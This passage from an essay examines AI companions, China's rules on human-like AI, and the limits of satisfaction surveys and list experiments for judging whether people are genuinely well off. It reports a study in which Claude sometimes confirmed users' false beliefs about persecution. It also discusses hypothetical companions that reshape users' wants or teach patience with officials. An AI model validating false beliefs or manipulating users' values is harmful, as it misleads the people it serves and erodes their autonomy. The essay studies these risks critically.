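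*AI Companions* (Linthicum, 2026), a report on a Stanford workshop with researchers, campaigners and AI companies, also recommends that companions serve as practice for human relationships rather than replacements, and that companies resist incentives to maximise engagement. It treats the overall effect of companions as an open question. Anthropic helped to organise the workshop, and OpenAI, Meta and Character.AI took part, so companies with an interest in the answer helped to shape the discussion, although advice to steer users towards human relationships does little to promote their products.

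An AI companion built to make its user content could still do so in a way the workshop did not intend. In an invented example, a woman wants to spend ten hours a week with other people but spends only four.

| What her companion does | Hours with people she wants | Hours with people she has | Shortfall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 10 | 4 | 6 |
| Keeps her talking to it | 10 | 3 | 7 |
| Helps her see friends | 10 | 9 | 1 |
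| Teaches her to prefer solitude | 3 | 3 | 0 |

A companion rewarded for use would keep its user talking and might leave her lonelier, as the French participants were. One rewarded for reducing her loneliness would get the most reward by teaching her to prefer solitude, if it could. This is another influence incentive, and rewarding contentment instead of use makes it stronger. A company that only wants her attention has little reason to make her content to be alone, and might lose her as a customer if it did.

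Nobody knows whether an AI companion could teach people to want less company. None of the experiments gave a chatbot that aim, and the French adults apparently went on wanting company. A child raised by AI companions from infancy might learn to want much less of it, as the daughter in the ten-wants example learned not to want to study, but nobody has evidence on that either.

Rulers also have less need to reduce the desire for company than most other desires. Unlike houses by the sea, friends need not be scarce, because people who want company can provide it for each other. If nobody has a job, people have plenty of time for one another, and rulers could help them meet at almost no cost by providing cafés, clubs and free transport.

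Rulers who feared a revolt might prefer companions that kept people at home, even if people were somewhat less content as a result. People who meet can compare complaints and organise, and Tocqueville thought that despots felt safest when their subjects were isolated from one another. Today's companions would probably leave people quiet and fond of their chatbots, but slightly lonelier than before.

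### China's rules on human-like AI

Participants in the Stanford workshop could not agree on how much emotional intimacy companions should foster, or on where protecting adults becomes paternalism. China's rules on AI services that imitate human personality and form emotional ties with users took effect on 15 July 2026. Article 8 bans companies from emotionally manipulating users or inducing them to become dependent. It also bans content that goes against the state's core values.

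One can read these rules as consumer protection. A ban on inducing dependence counters the commercial incentive to increase wanting without liking, and companies are unlikely to give up profitable features voluntarily when their competitors keep them. The draft that China's internet regulator published in December 2025 was more specific. It told companies not to make replacing social contact a design goal, and to remind people to take a break after two hours of continuous use. The evidence from France and from the ChatGPT users who took a break suggests that both requirements are sensible, and many Western critics of AI companions have asked for similar rules.

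The rules can also be read as a way for the state to control what a companion says. The official list of core values, which includes freedom and friendliness as well as patriotism and harmony, is so broad that officials largely decide what violates it. A man might tell his companion that he has lost his job because of a government policy and feels hopeless. The companion could comfort him, but its makers would be taking a risk if it said the policy was unjust or told him how other people had opposed it.

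Chinese law already restricts what newspapers and websites may publish, and the clause on core values also limits what AI companions may say. People tell companions things they would never write to a newspaper, and a companion can reply to each of them privately. The clause therefore extends censorship to conversations that used to take place between friends, where it was much harder to enforce.

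Both readings can be correct. A government may sincerely want to protect lonely people from exploitative companies and also want nobody but itself to influence their opinions. Enforcement would show which aim mattered more. If regulators punished popular services for features that kept users hooked, even when the conversations were politically harmless, that would suggest protecting users mattered more. If they acted mainly against companions that made political remarks, that would suggest the government cared more about controlling opinion.

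Even if the ban on dependence were strictly enforced, it would not prevent manufactured contentment. Rulers who want a contented population have good reason to forbid products that leave people craving and lonely. A companion might avoid making its user dependent and still use her affection for it to teach her patience with officials. That would be consistent with the core values, and the officials would decide whether it counted as emotional manipulation.

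## What reports of satisfaction can show

Rulers who had promised to make people content would probably cite a survey as proof that they had succeeded. Suppose 95% of people say they are satisfied with their lives. This shows that they are doing well only if they answered honestly, if their scores reflect how satisfied they feel, and if people who feel satisfied are doing well. A frightened man may lie to the interviewer. A woman who has lost a lot may give the same score as before because she now grades her life less strictly. Someone else may be delighted with an AI companion that has convinced her of things that aren't true.

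### Counting opinions that people hide

Researchers who study authoritarian countries often use a list experiment, which lets people reveal an opinion without stating it. Suppose they want to know how many people in a city are satisfied with their rulers. They divide 2,000 residents at random into two groups. The first group reads three harmless statements, such as "I enjoy cooking", and each person says how many are true of her, but not which. The second group reads the same three statements and a fourth, "I am satisfied with our rulers." If the average answer is 1.4 in the first group and 2.0 in the second, the extra 0.6 must come from the fourth statement, so about 60% are satisfied. If 90% say they are satisfied when an interviewer asks them directly, about 30% of residents seem to be hiding their discontent.

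An interviewer who hears "two" can't tell which two statements the person meant. But anyone in the second group who answers "none" reveals that she is dissatisfied, so researchers choose the harmless statements so that few people would reject all of them.

*Self-Censorship in Authoritarian States* reports four list experiments from an online survey in China, using common questions about support for the regime. Support was 16 to 22 percentage points lower in the list experiments than in answers to direct questions. In *Making the List*, Nicholson and Huang also found that Chinese people overstate their trust in government, though a majority still trusted the central government after adjusting for this. People both trusted and feared the central government more than local government. Nicholson and Huang found no evidence that most people supported the removal of presidential term limits.

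Evidence from Russia suggests caution about such gaps. In *Is Putin's popularity (still) real?*, Frye, Gehlbach and colleagues asked people how many politicians on a list they supported. In January 2015, the average was 1.11 without Vladimir Putin on the list and 1.92 with him, which implies that 81% supported him, close to the 86% who said so directly. By 2021 the gap between the two measures had grown to about 20 points, which may reflect growing fear. But Frye and colleagues also tried the method on people whom Russians had no obvious reason to lie about, such as the former Cuban leader Fidel Castro.

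| Person and date | Support when asked directly | Support in a list experiment |
|---|---|---|
| Vladimir Putin, March 2021 | 63% | 40% or 44%, depending on the list |
| Fidel Castro, March 2021 | 56% | 34% |
| Leonid Brezhnev, former Soviet leader, June 2021 | 61% | 39% |
| Pavel Grudinin, Communist candidate, June 2021 | 30% | 18% |
| Alexei Navalny, opposition leader, March 2021 | 22% | 23% |

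Measured support for Castro fell as much as support for Putin when researchers used lists instead of direct questions. The most likely explanation is that people undercount when a list gets longer, an error called artificial deflation. Frye and colleagues therefore think Putin was probably about as popular as the polls suggested, though they can't be sure. Navalny's result fits this explanation. Supporting him was dangerous, so some people probably hid their support from the interviewer, and the lists may have revealed that support while undercounting other people's.

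List experiments are also imprecise. With about 1,600 people in each survey, the estimates of Putin's support could be off by about 10 points in either direction, compared with 2 points for the direct question. The Chinese gaps of 16 to 22 points are no larger than the gap for Castro, so part of them may come from miscounting too.

Other methods may avoid the problem. Chen, Putterman and Ramos-Toro (2023), in *Gauging Preference for Democracy in Absence of Free Speech*, designed a task with money at stake that measures how much people favour democracy without using politically sensitive terms. They checked it on emigrants from Greater China living in North America, who could speak more freely.

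All these methods are designed to detect opinions that people hide, and they can't show whether rulers have changed what someone wants. After ten years with her companion, the mother in the ten-wants example would give the same answer in a list experiment as to an interviewer, and so would a woman whose rulers had met nine of her ten original wants. Rulers who had shaped their people's wants could invite foreign researchers to run list experiments and expect a favorable result.

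Rulers who relied on fear would have a different advantage, because a list experiment works only if people believe that nobody can work out their answers. They may not believe this if the AI asking the questions has talked to them every day for years. Published results can also influence what people think. Buckley, Marquardt and colleagues (2022) found in *Endogenous Popularity* that Russians supported their president less after hearing that he had become less popular. Rulers who announced that 95% of people were satisfied might win over some of the rest.

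### The same score on a different scale

An honest answer can still mislead, because a satisfaction scale has no fixed unit. Many surveys ask people to imagine a ladder on which 0 is the worst possible life for them and 10 is the best. If someone's idea of the best possible life changes, the same rung no longer means the same thing. Prati and Senik (2026), in *Is It Possible to Raise National Happiness?*, call this rescaling and describe it with a formula:

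reported score = (h − k) / d

Here h is how satisfied the person feels, measured on the scale she used at the start, k is how far the bottom of her scale has moved up since then, and d is the scale's current length divided by its original length. If nothing has changed, k is 0 and d is 1, so a person who feels 8 reports 8. If her scale has become a tenth longer but its bottom hasn't moved, she reports about 7.3. If the scale has moved up by two points but its length hasn't changed, she reports 6.

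Rulers would benefit if people's scales for rating satisfaction moved down. Suppose a woman feels 7 and reports 7. Her rulers then close the universities and stop her travelling, so that she feels 5. Meanwhile, her companion tells her so much about misery elsewhere that her scale drops by two points. She now reports a feeling of 5 as 7, so the survey shows no loss.

An older explanation for steady scores, the "hedonic treadmill", is that people's expectations change how satisfied they actually feel. If the companion had lowered her expectations in this way, she would feel 7 again. A hedonist would say that she had recovered, whereas in the rescaling case she still feels worse and only her score has recovered. Manufactured contentment requires a change in how people feel, but rescaling alone would produce the same scores and make the survey misleading. Prati and Senik say that no study has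 yet conclusively separated the two effects, and that both may happen at once.

Prati and Senik show what rescaling would imply if it were the whole explanation. They use surveys that ask people to score their past lives on today's ladder. In 1959, Americans gave their lives an average score of 6.58. In 1964, Americans scored their lives of five years earlier at 5.92, 0.66 lower. Prati and Senik attribute 0.12 of this gap to faulty memory, because people score their lives of two weeks ago about that much lower than they did at the time. The remaining 0.54 is their estimate of how far the scale moved up in five years.

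Nine such steps, ending in 2008, add up to a shift of 5.57 points. On this calculation, Americans' satisfaction roughly doubled while their reported scores showed no clear trend. If the scale stretched instead of shifting, satisfaction rose to about two and a half times its earlier level, and the average American in 2008 would have scored 17.2 on the 1959 ladder.

A score of 17.2 out of 10 is hard to interpret, and the calculation depends heavily on memory. In *Feeling Good Is Feeling Better*, an earlier study of more than 60,000 adults, Prati and Senik found that happy people exaggerate how much their lives have improved and unhappy people exaggerate how much theirs have got worse. The correction may therefore count some memory errors as changes in the scale. Prati and Senik assume that the average memory error is the same however far back people look. They tested this by asking 557 people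 in Britain to recall their income one and two years earlier, but people can look up their past income, unlike a past feeling. Still, they found a clear rise in satisfaction even when they assumed a memory error five times as large.

*Some evidence that people aren't getting happier over time* suggests a test that doesn't depend on memory. If people now need to feel much better to report the same score, a low score should be a weaker sign of serious unhappiness, and the link between low scores and decisions to make big life changes should have weakened over the years. As its title indicates, the post argues against a large hidden rise in happiness.

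Rescaling is more convincing as an explanation of reports made in a crisis. Ukrainians reported about the same satisfaction in 2023 as in 2018, although Russia had launched a full-scale invasion in between. After correcting for rescaling, Prati and Senik found that the war had done significant harm. Similarly, in three-quarters of the countries surveyed, people reported being at least as satisfied in 2020 as in the three years before the pandemic, while major anxiety and depression rose by about 25% worldwide. The corrected estimate for Ukraine may overstate the harm, because unhappy people tend to exaggerate decline, but it is harder to believe that the invasion made no difference to how people felt. If scores can stay level through a war without anyone trying to keep them up, a steady score under AI rulers would be weak evidence that people had lost nothing.

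### What people do and don't get used to

A 1978 study found that people paralysed in accidents rated themselves significantly less happy than a comparison group did, though still above the middle of the scale. People often cite the study as evidence that humans can get used to almost anything, but Prati and Senik point out that it did not find this. Later research on people who become disabled found that their satisfaction partly recovers. Some of this recovery may be rescaling, a change in how people use the scale rather than in how satisfied they are, because the way people with spinal cord injuries used a quality-of-life scale changed considerably over the five years after their accidents.

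These findings are consistent with the surveys in which disabled people rate their welfare as highly as other people do. Someone disabled from birth, unlike someone disabled later, has no earlier life to compare with and no loss to get over. The mother and the daughter in the ten-wants example differ in a similar way.

Poverty seems harder to get used to. Clark, d'Ambrosio and Ghislandi (2016), in *Adaptation to Poverty in Long-Run Panel Data*, used data on almost 54,000 people living in Germany between 1985 and 2012. People were less satisfied with their lives when they were poor, and less satisfied still when their poverty was more severe. Their satisfaction showed little sign of recovering while the poverty lasted, whatever its cause. If poor people had come to feel better or started rating their lives more generously, their scores should have risen, unless their circumstances were worsening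 at the same time.

This is reassuring about surveys, because Sen feared that deprived people would report being satisfied, and these Germans did not. However, they lived in a rich country with a free press and could see how other people lived, so their answers are weak evidence about someone like Sen's conditioned man. The data do suggest that rulers who left people poor could not rely on time alone to make them content.

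Frey and Stutzer present evidence that most of the benefit of extra income wears off within about a year, which suggests that people adapt to gains more readily than to poverty. Low satisfaction scores may therefore be better evidence of how people are doing than high ones. If people keep saying they are unhappy despite every encouragement to lower their standards, something is probably wrong, whereas people who say they are happy may be doing well or may have lowered their standards.

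### High ratings for harmful conversations

People may report their satisfaction accurately and still be satisfied with something that is bad for them. In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) looked for such cases in conversations between the public and Claude, Anthropic's chatbot.

Researchers used AI models to classify 1.5 million conversations with Claude from one week in December 2025. They rated a conversation as having "disempowerment potential" if it could give the user false beliefs, or if the user left moral judgements or important personal decisions to Claude. In some conversations, Claude confirmed users' suspicions that relatives or intelligence agencies were persecuting them. In others, it wrote romantic messages that users seemed to send word for word, returning each time to ask what to say next.

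Severe cases were rare. The most common kind, a severe risk of false beliefs, appeared in 0.076% of conversations, or about one in 1,300. At 100 million conversations a day, that would be 76,000 a day. Moderate or severe risk of any kind appeared in about 8% of conversations about relationships and lifestyle, compared with under 1% of those about software.

Sharma and colleagues classified a separate sample of more than 500,000 conversations that users had rated with a thumbs-up or thumbs-down. Those with moderate or severe disempowerment potential had a higher share of thumbs-up ratings than average. This doesn't show that these conversations harmed anyone. Patients also leave decisions to their doctors, and a shy man who asks for help with a love letter may get the letter he wanted.

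The researchers therefore also looked for signs that harm had occurred. Ratings were still above average where users had adopted false beliefs. Some of these users had ended relationships or confronted supposed conspirators, and most went on believing what Claude had told them. Where users had acted against their own values, ratings were well below average. Some had sent a message that Claude wrote and soon regretted it, saying things like "it wasn't me".

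Part of this contrast follows from the method, because the researchers treated regret as one sign that an action went against a user's values. People also choose which conversations to rate, and each rating covers a whole conversation, so nobody knows how the same users would have rated a more careful reply. The AI that classified the conversations was itself a version of Claude, though its judgements were usually close to those of human reviewers. Anthropic employs some of the researchers, but the results don't make its product look good.

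Even so, the contrast makes sense, because someone who regrets a message knows that something went wrong, while someone who believes a false story doesn't. Ratings can therefore reveal harm only if the user finds out about it and still has the values that make her object to it. They would miss the harm if a companion kept its user misinformed or changed her values so that she no longer objected.

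A hedonist could object to these conversations too. A thumbs-up records how a user feels at the time, but she may lose friends or money months later because of a false belief. A desire theorist could add that most people want their beliefs to be true, so a user who wrongly thinks she has uncovered a conspiracy has an unmet desire she doesn't know about.

Sharma and colleagues also tested whether training would discourage such replies. Companies often train chatbots with a preference model, which predicts the replies people will prefer. The researchers wrote 360 prompts that invited disempowering answers, generated 32 replies to each, and used a preference model to choose among them. The chosen replies were about as disempowering as the average reply. A model trained only on satisfaction might have chosen more disempowering ones, since this model had learned to favour helpful, honest and harmless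 answers.

### Using a product and wishing it didn't exist

Rulers could also cite people's behavior as evidence, for instance that everyone uses an AI companion every day and nobody gives it up. That wouldn't prove people are better off with it. Economists often infer benefit from use, but *When Product Markets Become Collective Traps* (Bursztyn, Handel and colleagues, 2024) found that this inference can be badly wrong.

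Researchers asked more than 1,000 American college students how much money they would want for giving up TikTok or Instagram for four weeks. The offers were real, so students had a reason to answer truthfully. TikTok users wanted $55 on average to give it up while everyone else carried on. The researchers then asked about a scheme in which all the participating students at a university would give it up together if two-thirds of the university's students signed up. TikTok users would have paid $24 on average to make this happen. Instagram users wanted an average of $47 to give it up alone, but would have paid $6 for everyone in the scheme to give it up together.

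These two answers show what a typical user loses in each situation. If a campus without TikTok counts as zero, the averages are as follows.

| Situation for one student | Average value over four weeks |
|---|---|
| Nobody on campus uses TikTok | $0 |
| Everyone uses it, including her | −$24 |
| Everyone uses it except her | −$79 |

Some students are worse off because TikTok exists, but would be even worse off if they alone left it. The most common reason students gave for staying was fear of missing out. Not all users wanted everybody off the platform they used, but 60% of TikTok users and 46% of Instagram users would have paid for that.

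A general dislike of technology companies probably doesn't explain the result, because students did not want to get rid of map apps in the same way. But only about half of those who began the surveys agreed to join the deactivation study, and people willing to give up social media may like it less than others do. Participants also thought the Instagram scheme had only about a 45% chance of going ahead. Students who thought it more likely were more eager to have everyone off Instagram, so doubts about the scheme may have made the result look weaker than it was.

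*Product market traps in social media*, a later summary by Bursztyn, Handel and colleagues (2026), points out that a company can increase demand for its product by making life worse for people who don't use it. Rulers could do the same with an AI companion. If friends arranged their meetings through it and offices stopped answering letters, nearly everyone would use it, and many might honestly say they would hate to lose it. To find out whether it had improved their lives, researchers would have to ask them whether they would prefer that nobody had one.

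### Five checks and how rulers could defeat them

Since neither answers nor behaviour is enough, outsiders might ask rulers to pass further checks. The table gives the theory of welfare each check serves best and the results independent researchers might expect for the mother and daughter in the ten-wants example.

| Check | Theory it serves best | Likely result for the mother | Likely result for the daughter |
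|---|---|---|---|
| Objective indicators | Objective-list theory | Good for health and housing, poor for study and access to news | The same |
| Exposure to alternatives | Desire theory that counts well-informed wants | Some old wants might return | Unclear |
| Informed endorsement | Sumner's theory of authentic happiness | She might object | She might approve |
| Comparison with unexposed groups | Any theory, once it says what to measure | Different wants from similar women | Different wants from similar girls |
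| Freedom to leave | Desire theory | She might leave if her old wants returned | She might stay |

**Objective indicators.** Life expectancy, child deaths and years of schooling don't depend on anyone's mood. They would show if rulers left people hungry or ill, but not if rulers replaced people's wants, unless they also covered things like education and freedom. Prati and Senik compare their corrected happiness scores with an index that combines life expectancy, schooling, income and liberal democracy. AI rulers could publish only the figures for life expectancy and income and still have impressive statistics. They could also make the numbers up. People would notice if their own children were dying, but they could not add up deaths across the country without information from elsewhere. For a hedonist or a desire theorist, even accurate indicators are only indirect evidence.

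**Exposure to alternatives.** Giving people a year abroad or a supply of foreign books, the kind of test that Khader's approach invites, could show whether they still wanted their old lives. The result would depend heavily on how researchers ran the test. Free access to foreign news had almost no effect on Chen and Yang's students until the researchers encouraged them to read it. Rulers could therefore open a library of foreign books, encourage nobody to use it, and cite the lack of readers as proof of contentment. They could also choose unappealing alternatives, for instance by sending girls to a university made dreary on purpose.

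Researchers would have to interpret satisfaction scores carefully, because a girl who reports 8 before a year abroad and 6 afterwards may feel just as happy but have seen a better life than she had thought possible. Her next choices would be better evidence, though the year abroad could have shaped her wants as well.

**Informed endorsement.** Someone could explain to the mother how her companion changed her wants, tell her what she lost and what the rulers saved, and ask whether she approves. If she does, Sumner would have more reason to count her happiness as authentic. But if the rulers control all information, they would write the explanation. The users in Sharma and colleagues' study who gave a thumbs-up to false stories also endorsed what they had been told, and any interviewer would have thought them sincere.

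Telling her the truth might not help either, if the rulers had already changed the values she used to judge it. Independent researchers could record her views before the companion started work and treat those as her answer. A ruler could defeat this by claiming that the early records were lost, or by asking for consent only once people were content. The method also wouldn't work for the daughter, because she has no earlier views to record.

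If only some towns had AI companions, researchers could compare them with similar towns that had none. This would show what the companions had changed, but not which changes were good. A hedonist would compare how people felt during the day, while an objective-list theorist would compare their friendships and knowledge. Neither could rely on average satisfaction scores alone, since residents of different towns might use the scales differently.

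Researchers would also need to compare whole towns rather than individuals. In the TikTok example, a student who uses the app is $55 better off than one who goes without it alone, but $24 worse off than a student on a campus that doesn't have it. Researchers who took the app away from a few scattered students would therefore find that it benefits its users, but if they compared whole campuses, they would find that it harms them. Rulers could exploit this by allowing only studies of individuals. They could also keep the towns without companions poor, so that life with a companion looked better, or give everyone a companion so that there was nobody to compare them with.

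**Freedom to leave.** People who could easily go elsewhere and choose to stay give better evidence than people who are stuck. A desire theorist would see their staying as a sign that they get more of what they want where they are. The option to leave would also give them some leverage over their rulers. But the option is real only if people have somewhere to go that the same rulers don't control, enough money to live on, and a way to leave together with friends and family. If they can't leave together, people may stay because everyone else does, as students do on TikTok. Even if the border were open, rulers who controlled the news could keep people from leaving by convincing them that life on the other side was terrible.

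Departures can also raise a country's average satisfaction without making anyone who stays happier. Suppose 90 people score their lives at 8 and 10 people score theirs at 3, for an average of 7.5. If those 10 leave, the average rises to 8. Huxley's Controllers would get this benefit from sending their misfits to islands. For a fair survey, researchers would have to find the people who had left, include their scores, and ask why they went. Those people could compare life inside and outside the country from experience, so rulers who wanted to protect a high score would have good reason to keep the emigrants' accounts from reaching anyone at home.
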